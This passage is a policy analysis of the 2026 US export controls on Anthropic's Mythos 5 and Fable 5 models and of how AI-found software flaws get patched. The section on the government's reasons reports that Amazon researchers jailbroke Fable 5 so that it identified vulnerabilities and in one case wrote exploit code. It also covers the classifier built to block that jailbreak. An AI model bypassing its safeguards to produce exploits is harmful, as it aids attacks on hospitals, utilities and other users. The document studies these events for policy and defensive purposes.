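Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal powers that Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

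Neither power fit the order well. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives seemed to agree, because in January 2026 it passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

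### Why did the government act?

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, that Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. He gave no evidence for this risk, and Anthropic complained the same evening that the letter contained no specific details.

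The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* adds a second reported reason, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models.

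The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

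Anthropic later tested its argument by giving other models the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could also write the one exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the results are specific enough that the government or Amazon could have disputed them.

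If the results are right, the ability that Amazon exposed had foreign availability, since a Chinese model already offered it. The full abilities of Mythos 5 were not available from foreign suppliers. The case for the control therefore depended on whether the jailbreak gave access to those full abilities or only to tasks that weaker models could also do. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked a similar question in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had evaluated all of them against one standard.

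### On what terms did access return?

In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

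In the following days Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also says that the government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

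Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do in return in the letter that withdrew the controls. Hindustan Times reports that the company would look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

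After the order ended, the licence requirement was gone, but officials still had a say in who received the strongest model, Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when the remaining partners, including foreign ones, could use it.

### Did the directive serve any of the three purposes?

No Chinese model came close to Mythos 5 at writing exploits, so there was something to deny China. But Anthropic had already restricted Mythos 5 to selected partners, so the order could add protection only against leaks and the partners' foreign employees. Fable 5 was open to the public, and a jailbreak that unlocked its full abilities would have given Chinese intelligence a better tool than any Chinese company could supply, but the jailbreak that Amazon found apparently gave Chinese intelligence nothing new. Chinese companies could not distil either model while both were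 switched off, but this delayed them by days at most.

The directive did more harm than good to the effort to fix flaws. The White House's strategy that spring had been to let American companies fix as many as possible before adversaries had similar models, and the directive took the best tool away from the people doing this work. The organisations on Lutnick's list lost 14 days, and everyone else lost at least 18. If the lead over open-weight models is four to seven months, 18 days is between a twelfth and a seventh of it. Defenders still had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the actual loss was smaller, but Chinese developers kept working throughout.

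The order might even have delayed repairs to Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein points out that a control covering Anthropic's foreign employees can shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter of 26 June removed that obstacle for Mythos 5, but only after two weeks.

The result for criminals and other third parties is similar to the result for China. A gang could have used the jailbreak to find some minor flaws, but it could have found the same ones with other publicly available models. The new classifier probably did make Fable 5 a little harder to misuse. Building it doesn't seem to have required a worldwide shutdown, unless Anthropic would otherwise have refused.

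### The best case for the directive

Officials did not know on 12 June what Anthropic's tests would later show. They had a report that the safeguards on a public model had failed, and it came from a company with strong commercial reasons to want Anthropic to succeed. Anthropic had said that the underlying model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than almost any human expert. If the jailbreak had given users full access to that ability, criminals and foreign intelligence services could have used it until someone stopped them.

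Wrongly leaving the model online could also have done more lasting harm than wrongly shutting it down, because the government can reverse a shutdown within days but cannot undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power company. An official who saw a one-in-ten chance that the jailbreak was serious could reasonably have wanted the model offline while engineers checked. If Sacks's account is accurate, the government first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily and issued the order only after the company refused. The shutdown ended with better safeguards and promises of earlier testing, neither of which depended on a large lead over China.

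This justifies a short suspension of Fable 5, but the government also restricted Mythos 5. The jailbreak was irrelevant to that model because its users were trusted partners who already had most of its abilities. The reported leaks might have justified restricting it, but officials have not explained how. A rule based on nationality was also a strange response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use one as easily as a foreign spy.

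Eighteen days is also hard to defend, because the most useful check was whether weaker models could do the same things, and Anthropic reported a first comparison on the evening of the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The government had also been in a dispute with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Even officials with a sound security concern would have struggled to convince anyone that they were applying a neutral standard.

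More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. On 22 June, with the order still in force, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI capable of overwhelming existing defences was months away. They advised organisations to use AI tools to find vulnerabilities earlier (Regan, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*), although one of the five governments had just switched off the best such tools.

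### Can blocking a model ever be more than temporary?

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn argue in CyberScoop that controls like the June directive can only be temporary, because other companies soon catch up and some publish their models' weights. They conclude that the only long-term solution is to invest in defence. AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but someone also has to make sure the patches work and install them without breaking anything. Ji and Lohn want the government to take charge of this, and they criticise it for cutting resources at CISA, the American agency responsible for civilian cyber defence.

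Ji and Lohn are right that the controls are temporary, but they may overstate how quickly the controls expire, since AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 several months behind the best American models. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Ji and Lohn's criticism is strongest against the June directive, because it took away the defenders' best tool while creating the delay.

This argument is weaker against controls in general, because a temporary restriction can serve as Toner's "adaptation buffer" while the investment takes effect. The two policies conflict only when officials treat the restriction as a substitute for the investment, or when the restriction also applies to defenders.

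### What did the directive cost America's allies?

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost both models without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey argue that this changed how other countries have to think about American AI. A foreign hospital or bank that uses a frontier model to defend its network now depends on a service that Washington can withdraw within hours. The French president said that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

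Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal on purpose, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia restored its system, and China built one. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. They expect AI to produce similar duplication, because no promise of continued access is ever fully credible.

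But most allies cannot copy that solution. Training a leading model costs two to three and a half times as much each year as the year before, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that nearly all other countries will be unable to keep up. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources, run some models on their own machines and keep open-weight models in reserve.

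Most of the strong open-weight models are Chinese, so an American control meant to hold China back may give allies a reason to rely on China instead. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the danger to allies is still mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions exploit basic failures, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, that an organisation can fix without a frontier model. They also warn that allies cannot be sure of continued access to Chinese models. An ally can keep the weights it has already downloaded, but Beijing has drafted its own export ban and could withhold the next generation.

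## How do patches change what attackers and defenders gain?

A restriction on a model stops protecting people as soon as someone else offers an equally capable model, but an installed patch keeps working however good the attackers' models become. The lasting benefit of a short lead therefore depends on how quickly software is repaired, and on the attackers, who can learn from every patch a software maker releases.

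### From discovery to installation

In November 2021 a security researcher found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that much other software uses to keep records. The researcher reported it on 24 November to Apache, which maintains Log4j, and Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw publicly on 9 December. Lohn and Jackson (2022) write in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* that this head start, along with security teams working around the clock, helped keep the damage below the worst fears. Four months later, vulnerable systems were still all over the internet.

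Most flaws go through the same steps. Someone finds the flaw and reports it. The software's maker checks the report, then writes and releases a patch, which each user has to install.

AI has made finding flaws faster, but it has begun to slow the checking of reports, because a person usually has to read each one and decide whether the flaw is real. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how AI-generated reports are arriving faster than people can check them. It names two programmes that shut because of the backlog, one for the data-transfer tool cURL and one run by the company HackerOne.

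Installing a patch usually takes much longer than writing it. Lohn and Jackson cite research showing that about 80% of flaws have a patch by the time they become public, and that about 80% of the rest get one within two months. In the data they use, only about half of all machines had the patch for a typical flaw after 100 days.

Administrators often have good reasons to delay installing a patch. A faulty patch can stop a hospital's records system just as an attack can, so they want to test it first, and some organisations can't tolerate the downtime.

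A patch also does not remove an attacker who broke in before it was installed. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes spies who plant programs on routers and similar devices to keep hidden access. Kutscher reports that one of these programs routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups, and that its users have gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days.

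### Why can a patch make some systems less safe?

When a software maker releases a patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program. The changed lines show where the flaw was. An attacker who could not have found the flaw alone can then write an exploit for it and use it against anyone who has not yet updated.

A patch can protect the users who install it while putting the rest at greater risk, because it can reveal the flaw to attackers. Suppose 1,000 clinics run the same program, and attackers have a one-in-ten chance of discovering a certain flaw in it this year. Without a patch, the expected number of clinics in danger is 100. Now suppose the maker releases a patch, and attackers work out the flaw from it within days, when only 400 clinics have installed it. Those 400 are safe from the flaw, but the other 600 are all in danger.

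The one-in-ten chance that attackers know about the flaw will rise to near certainty when an open-weight model that can find it comes out. Without a patch, all 1,000 clinics will then be in danger. The maker does better to release the patch early enough for most clinics to install it before that model comes out than to keep quiet about the flaw.

Once a patch is public, an attacker's model also needs only to write an exploit for a flaw somebody else has found, rather than find one itself. Kimi K3 still could not complete that work for Chrome in July 2026, but many other programs are easier to attack than a browser, and a weaker model may be enough for those. Restricting the strongest model therefore gives late updaters less protection after a patch is released than before.

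### How much does a lead of a few months achieve?

In a hypothetical example, a developer lends a new model to software makers, who use it to find a batch of software flaws on the first day. A rival's model with the same ability appears L days later. Each flaw on each machine counts as one instance, so a flaw on a thousand machines counts as a thousand instances.

Let s be the share of instances that anyone ever fixes, and d the number of days until the makers release their patches. Let h be the half-life of installation, which is the time in which users fix half of the remaining fixable instances. If the lead is at least d days, the share still exposed when the rival arrives is:

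1 − s × (1 − 2^(−(L − d)/h))

Suppose users eventually fix 80% of instances, the patches take 60 days and the half-life is 30 days. With a lead of 60 days, the patches come out on the day the rival arrives, so 100% of instances are exposed. With a lead of 90 days, one half-life has passed, so users have fixed half of that 80% and 60% of instances remain exposed. With a lead of 180 days, four half-lives have passed and 25% remain exposed.

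The table varies the half-life and keeps the other assumptions.

| Half-life of installation | Exposed after a 60-day lead | 90-day lead | 120-day lead | 180-day lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 100% | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 30 days | 100% | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| 60 days | 100% | 77% | 60% | 40% |

Faster patching can replace a longer lead. If users install patches twice as fast, with a half-life of 15 days instead of 30, a lead of 120 days leaves the same 25% exposed as a lead of 180 days did before, so the lead can be two months shorter. IFP's estimate implies that a government would have to halve the compute available to Chinese laboratories to gain about three months of lead.

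Writing patches faster also helps, but each day saved has only the same effect as one more day of lead. No lead is long enough to help with the 20% of instances that nobody ever fixes.

The formula overstates the danger by assuming that the rival finds every flaw on the day it arrives. But it also leaves out attackers who learn about the flaws from the patches before then, which makes the danger look smaller than it is.

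### How fast do defenders install patches?

The best recent figures cover flaws that attackers are already using. The American agency CISA publishes a list of these flaws, so an organisation that ignores an entry is taking a known risk.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion records of how organisations fixed the flaws on CISA's list. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9% stayed open with no prospect of a fix. Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells vulnerability management software and has an interest in showing that current methods fail, but the records are far more extensive than any survey.

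These figures give rough values for the formula. If users eventually fix 91% of instances and 35% are still open after 28 days, the half-life is about 16 days. People hurry to fix flaws that CISA has listed, so a patch for a flaw that nobody has yet attacked will probably spread more slowly.

Patching looks worse by other measures. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) finds that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi gives a median of only nine days between detecting an instance of a flaw and closing it. The two medians are compatible, because a company with a thousand computers may fix the typical one in nine days and still need six weeks to reach the last.

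The slowdown has more to do with the number of flaws than with effort. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that, among the more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data, the median number of listed flaws to patch rose from 11 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. In Abbasi's records, instances grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Organisations closed more of them than ever, but the backlog at day 28 still grew from 31 million to 184 million.

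Verizon's data end in autumn 2025, before the models of 2026. If AI multiplies the number of flaws that software makers find and patch, users will have even more patches to install. If an access restriction then gives defenders a few months to search for flaws, software makers could release patches faster than users can install them.

Figures on industrial equipment are harder to find. Verizon reports that 38% of breaches at manufacturers came through exploited flaws, compared with 31% across all industries. But many of those breaches may have started on office computers, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast factories patch their industrial equipment.

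The next table combines these speeds with the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured for Chinese open-weight models. It assumes that patches take 60 days and that users never fix 9% of instances. The half-life for industrial equipment is a guess.

| Kind of system | Half-life | Exposed after four months | Exposed after seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company networks, flaws on CISA's list | 16 days | 16% | 9% |
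| Typical machines in Lohn and Jackson's data | 100 days | 69% | 41% |
| Industrial equipment (assumed) | 270 days | 87% | 71% |

A lead of this size gives a well-run company enough time to install most of its suppliers' security patches, but it is probably much too short for a waterworks. A government that restricts a model to protect its waterworks would need a far longer lead or another safeguard, such as disconnecting their control systems from the internet.

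### How fast do attackers use new flaws?

Attackers have become much faster at exploiting flaws. In 2018 they took an average of 63 days after a patch came out, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average had fallen to minus one day, and in 2025 it was about minus seven, meaning that the first attacks usually came before the patch.

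Patching still helps even though the average is minus seven days. Someone who patches on the first day is safe from every attacker who tries the flaw later, and there are usually many. The average also covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they used in secret for months can lower it a lot.

*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from the security company VulnCheck, gives a broader count. It covers 495 flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026 and uses the earliest evidence that anyone has exploited each one. Attackers had exploited 23% of these by the day the flaw became public, down from 29% in 2025. The first evidence of exploitation came within the following month for another 15%, and more than a year after publication for about 30%. Old flaws remain useful to attackers because many systems never get the patch.

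The trend in 2026 is mixed. The median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month, almost the same number as in the same periods of 2024 and 2025, even though researchers were publishing far more flaws. VulnCheck warns that these numbers will grow, because evidence of an attack often surfaces long afterwards.

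AI had not caused a surge of quick attacks by mid-2026. A VulnCheck researcher quoted by Infosecurity Magazine concludes that frontier models are currently more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. He may be right, but developers kept their strongest hacking models from the general public during those months, so the figures could also mean that the restrictions worked or that attackers had not yet caught up. Kutscher likewise does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

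### Does more searching help attackers or defenders?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that when both sides get better at finding flaws, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

In their model, a piece of software has a fixed number of flaws. An attacker and a defender each search it and find a random selection of the flaws. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender missed it.

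Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the defender has missed eight of the ten, so the attacker can expect 1.6 of its two flaws to work. If both search harder and find five each, the attacker can expect 2.5 usable flaws. If each finds eight, the number falls back to 1.6 because the defender has missed only two, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero.

How much the defender gains depends on how close it comes to finding every flaw. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the defender rarely patches one the attacker has found. When both search heavily, few flaws are left unfound, so the two sides find mostly the same ones.

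The same calculation applies to access restrictions. If a developer gives a strong AI model only to defenders, they may find eight of the ten flaws while attackers still find two, which leaves the attackers with an expected 0.4 usable flaws. When the attackers get an equally good model, that number rises back to 1.6 unless the defenders have found the rest by then. A short lead therefore helps most with software that defenders can search almost completely.

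The opposite can happen to an organisation that falls behind. If attackers find eight flaws and the defender finds two, the attackers have 6.4 usable flaws on average. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning to such organisations, which may face AI-equipped attackers long before they can use AI well themselves.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides find flaws independently. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate favours the defender. This matters for near-equal rivals because two developers who train on much the same data, or one who distils the other's model, may build models that find the same flaws. Software makers who search with one model would then remove many of the flaws that the other could have found. The overlap may not be complete, though, and a rival will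 look hardest for flaws that the defenders' model tends to miss.

The model also assumes that the defender fixes each flaw as soon as it finds it. But a flaw can remain open on millions of machines after the software maker has released a patch. Lohn and Jackson examine this problem.

One study combined data on how long people take to write patches, write exploits and install patches, then changed each speed in turn. Eliminating the delay in writing patches would lower the peak share of exposed computers by only about 13%. Making installation five times faster would lower the peak by about 25% and would have a much larger effect after 100 days. The study gives that later reduction as "400 percent", which cannot be literally true but probably means that exposure would be about five times as high without the improvement.

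In their most worrying result, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than today if AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly. Attackers could use an exploit at once, while defenders would still have to wait for people to install the patch. So even if two rival countries had equally good AI and used it equally well, both could be easier to attack for a while. A developer that wants its model to help defenders should therefore put effort into making patches faster to test and install.

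### Do flaws run out when AI also writes the code?

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume in their model that software has a limited number of flaws and that nobody adds new ones, so defenders win in the long run. They acknowledge that the second assumption is artificial. They conclude that defence would gain decisively if defenders found most of the flaws in their systems, and found them faster than programmers introduced new ones.

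Whether searchers can find all the existing flaws depends on how they search. Lohn and Jackson compare people with "fuzzing", an automatic method that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Once a search has run ten times as long, fuzzing finds new flaws at about one-thousandth of its earlier rate, while a group of human experts still finds them at about 40% of theirs.

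A faster fuzzer therefore helps defenders, because it quickly finds everything it is likely to find, perhaps before the software goes on sale. A tool that can keep discovering new kinds of flaws, as people do, is more dangerous, because running it faster means it keeps finding more flaws in software already in use. Lohn and Jackson warn in their 2022 study that such tools might do more harm than good.

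Mythos and its competitors look more like the second kind of tool, since they read code and reason about it, but that doesn't settle whether flaws run out. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that severe flaws are usually fairly easy to spot for someone reading the right code. It therefore predicts that later models will find less than Mythos did, because Mythos had the first chance to find the easy ones. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, leaves open both the supply of flaws and whether AI will be able to find the subtle ones.

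New code makes the problem harder. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites some experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases. If AI lets people write several times as much software, the number of new flaws could grow even with each program no worse than before.

Suppose programmers add 50 flaws a month to a company's software, and the company finds and fixes 20% of the existing flaws each month. The total settles at 250, because 20% of 250 is 50. If AI triples the amount of new code, and with it the number of new flaws, but the company still fixes only 20% a month, the total rises towards 750. If the company also triples its repair rate to 60% a month, the total stays at 250.

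Defenders can be better off even if flaws never run out, as long as they fix flaws faster than new ones appear. The models that write code can also check it, and a flaw that a company finds before release needs no patch. Attackers then can't find the flaw by comparing patched and unpatched code, and no machines are left waiting for an update. For this reason, new code from a careful company may well become safer than old code.

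Less careful companies may never check the software they ask an AI to write, such as a booking system for a small clinic, and may not notice when it needs a patch. Each such program could have its own flaws, with no software maker looking for them. Over time, flaws may become rarer in software that millions of people share and more common in programs with one owner.

### Will attackers keep their advantage?

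One strong argument that defence will eventually win is that many people use the same software. When Google fixes a flaw in its browser, for example, the fix can protect every user, while attackers have to keep finding new flaws. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* adds that defensive AI systems could share what they find, so that a discovery by one quickly protects everyone with the same program. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* also expects defence to win in the long run, but warns that slow updates and old systems will leave people badly exposed for some time.

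CSIS takes a similar view with stronger conditions. It believes AI can transform American cyber defence if governments and companies act quickly, but expects severe vulnerability in the meantime. The best results of AI-assisted defence have so far come from pilot projects and controlled tests, so a lot of work remains before ordinary networks benefit.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, gives three reasons why attackers might gain more than defenders. The first is cost, because the strongest AI models need a lot of computing power to run, and a defender has to check everything while an attacker can pick one promising target. If a thorough check costs $100 per file, a company with 10,000 files has to spend $1 million to check them all. An attacker can try 100 files for $10,000 and go elsewhere if they contain nothing useful.

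This argument is much stronger for a program with a single owner than for shared software, where one check can benefit a million users at a tiny cost to each. If AI greatly increases the number of single-owner programs, the CNAS argument will apply to a growing share of the world's software.

CNAS's second reason is that AI may soon carry out whole attacks at machine speed, without waiting for people to plan each step. The third is that attackers can tolerate unreliable tools. A criminal whose AI ruins the wrong computer loses little, but a hospital whose AI installs a faulty patch may have to cancel surgeries. This risk would slow the installation of patches, which Lohn and Jackson identify as the most important step. Better testing could reduce the problem, although hospitals will reasonably want evidence that a tool works before they let it change their systems.

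Patches are also only part of a network's protection. Lohn collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and one of the latter is that an attacker has to get through all the defences. If a network has three independent safeguards that each stop nine attempts out of ten, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. If AI lets an attacker make ten times as many attempts, a fourth independent safeguard of the same quality cancels out the increase. Real safeguards are less independent, since one stolen administrator's password may defeat several, but the example shows that defenders need not match every increase in attacks with an equal increase in effort.

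Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour attack or defence. One reason is that optimists and pessimists are partly talking about different systems. The optimists' case fits browsers, phones and large cloud services, which have capable owners and update automatically, while the pessimists' case fits waterworks, small businesses and one-off programs. CNAS says the outcome depends on what governments and developers do.

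How often capability controls would be needed depends on which side of this dispute is right. If the supply of serious flaws in important software shrinks, a few months of restricted access could get defenders through the worst period, and later models would find much less to attack. If every new generation of models finds new flaws, defenders will need another head start each time. Developers would have to restrict each new model, and their competitors would have to keep doing the same.

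## Did holding back the strongest cyber models give defenders time?

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest hacking model to selected defenders before anyone else could use it. Some large companies used this head start to fix hundreds of flaws within weeks. Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By early November, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported.

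### What is an adaptation buffer?

Helen Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time defenders have to prepare for a dangerous capability, from when people can clearly foresee it until it is widely available.

Suppose a closed model can take over a typical office network in April, and an open-weight model can do the same in October. If nobody expected this before April, defenders have six months to prepare. If tests in January had already shown that the capability was close, they could have had nine months.

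Toner therefore sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping new models private, and researchers can get better at forecasting what the next models will do. She also warns that the buffer can end suddenly if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Much of what she suggests doing with the time doesn't require access to a restricted model. For instance, governments can train power station and waterworks operators and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. A hospital that has practised working without its computers is safer no matter which model its attackers have.

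A narrower use of the buffer is to give defenders access first, so they can use the new model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have anything as good. Willison (2026) supported Anthropic's decision on the day it was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

### Who received Mythos Preview?

Anthropic launched its early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

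Most of these partners make software that many other people run, so one repair can protect millions of users. For example, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic announced the programme.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water and healthcare among the new sectors, and estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Power and water companies are among the slowest to install patches, so they probably needed the extra time most. But most of them got the model eight weeks after the big software companies did.

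Anthropic opened the programme much further on 6 October, when it merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access also allows simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar targets. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access.

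### How many of the flaws did anyone fix?

Anthropic published its first detailed results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious ratings. Cloudflare, which runs and protects a large part of the web, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

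Mozilla is close to an ideal recipient of early access. It owns the code, employs people who can fix it and can send the fixed version to users automatically. Few other organisations control all of those steps.

The totals published in October were much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that software makers had released just over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the total.

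That percentage is only a rough guide. The data came from 33 reports, and the organisations sorted their findings in different ways, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes. Some may have counted flaws but not patches. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check this without data from the other partners.

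The open-source figures are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes each stage. The next table shows the May update beside Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, last updated on 2 November. The May column includes only flaws rated serious, while the November column includes flaws of every severity.

| Stage | 22 May, serious flaws | 2 November, all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
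| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patch released | 75 | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | no figure | no figure |

Checking the possible flaws the models found is slow, and by November people had examined only about a sixth of them. They confirmed more than nine in ten of those they checked. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without the usual outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

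Maintainers had patched about 14% of the reported flaws in the May column and 12% in the November one. In May, Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed for a repair, it was probably missing some quietly released patches, and maintainers were overloaded.

By November, the 90-day period no longer explained the slow progress on the older reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 known patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates.

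Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is harsher. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares Anthropic's 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". The 217 are flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard's 629 covers every patch Anthropic knows of. Garrity's comparison also includes tens of thousands of possible flaws that maintainers had never heard about. It is fairer to compare 629 patches with 5,087 reports, though the result is still poor.

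The dashboard's last update came almost seven months after the programme began. By then, much of the time Anthropic could expect to gain from its restriction had passed, because AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months for Chinese open-weight models. Installing patches takes more time. If a typical patch reaches half of all machines after 100 days, as in the data Lohn and Jackson used, a patch released on 2 November would reach half of them in February 2027.

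On 8 October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It launched a free scanning service for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure.

### Did OpenAI undercut Anthropic?

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within a month, so it could have made Anthropic's restriction nearly useless by offering the same abilities to everyone Anthropic had turned away. Instead, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and kept GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, for defenders in a programme called Daybreak. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that both GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview were withheld from the public because of concerns about misuse.

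Anthropic soon adopted a similar arrangement. On 2 June it said that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. A week later it publicly released Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Anthropic had therefore withheld this level of ability entirely from the public for only nine weeks. After that, keeping it from criminals depended on how well the safeguards worked.

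Competition may have hastened this change, although Anthropic had always said it wanted to release such models eventually. OpenAI kept limits on its models as they improved. In September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber capability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The public version refused advanced cyber requests.

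These events count against the claim that companies drop restrictions as soon as a competitor is level with them. Neither company is known to have signed an agreement with the other, yet both withheld their strongest cyber functions for months, probably because doing so did their business little harm. Most customers want help with writing or programming and lose little when a model refuses to attack a network, while a company whose model helped to shut down a hospital would face lawsuits and angry politicians.

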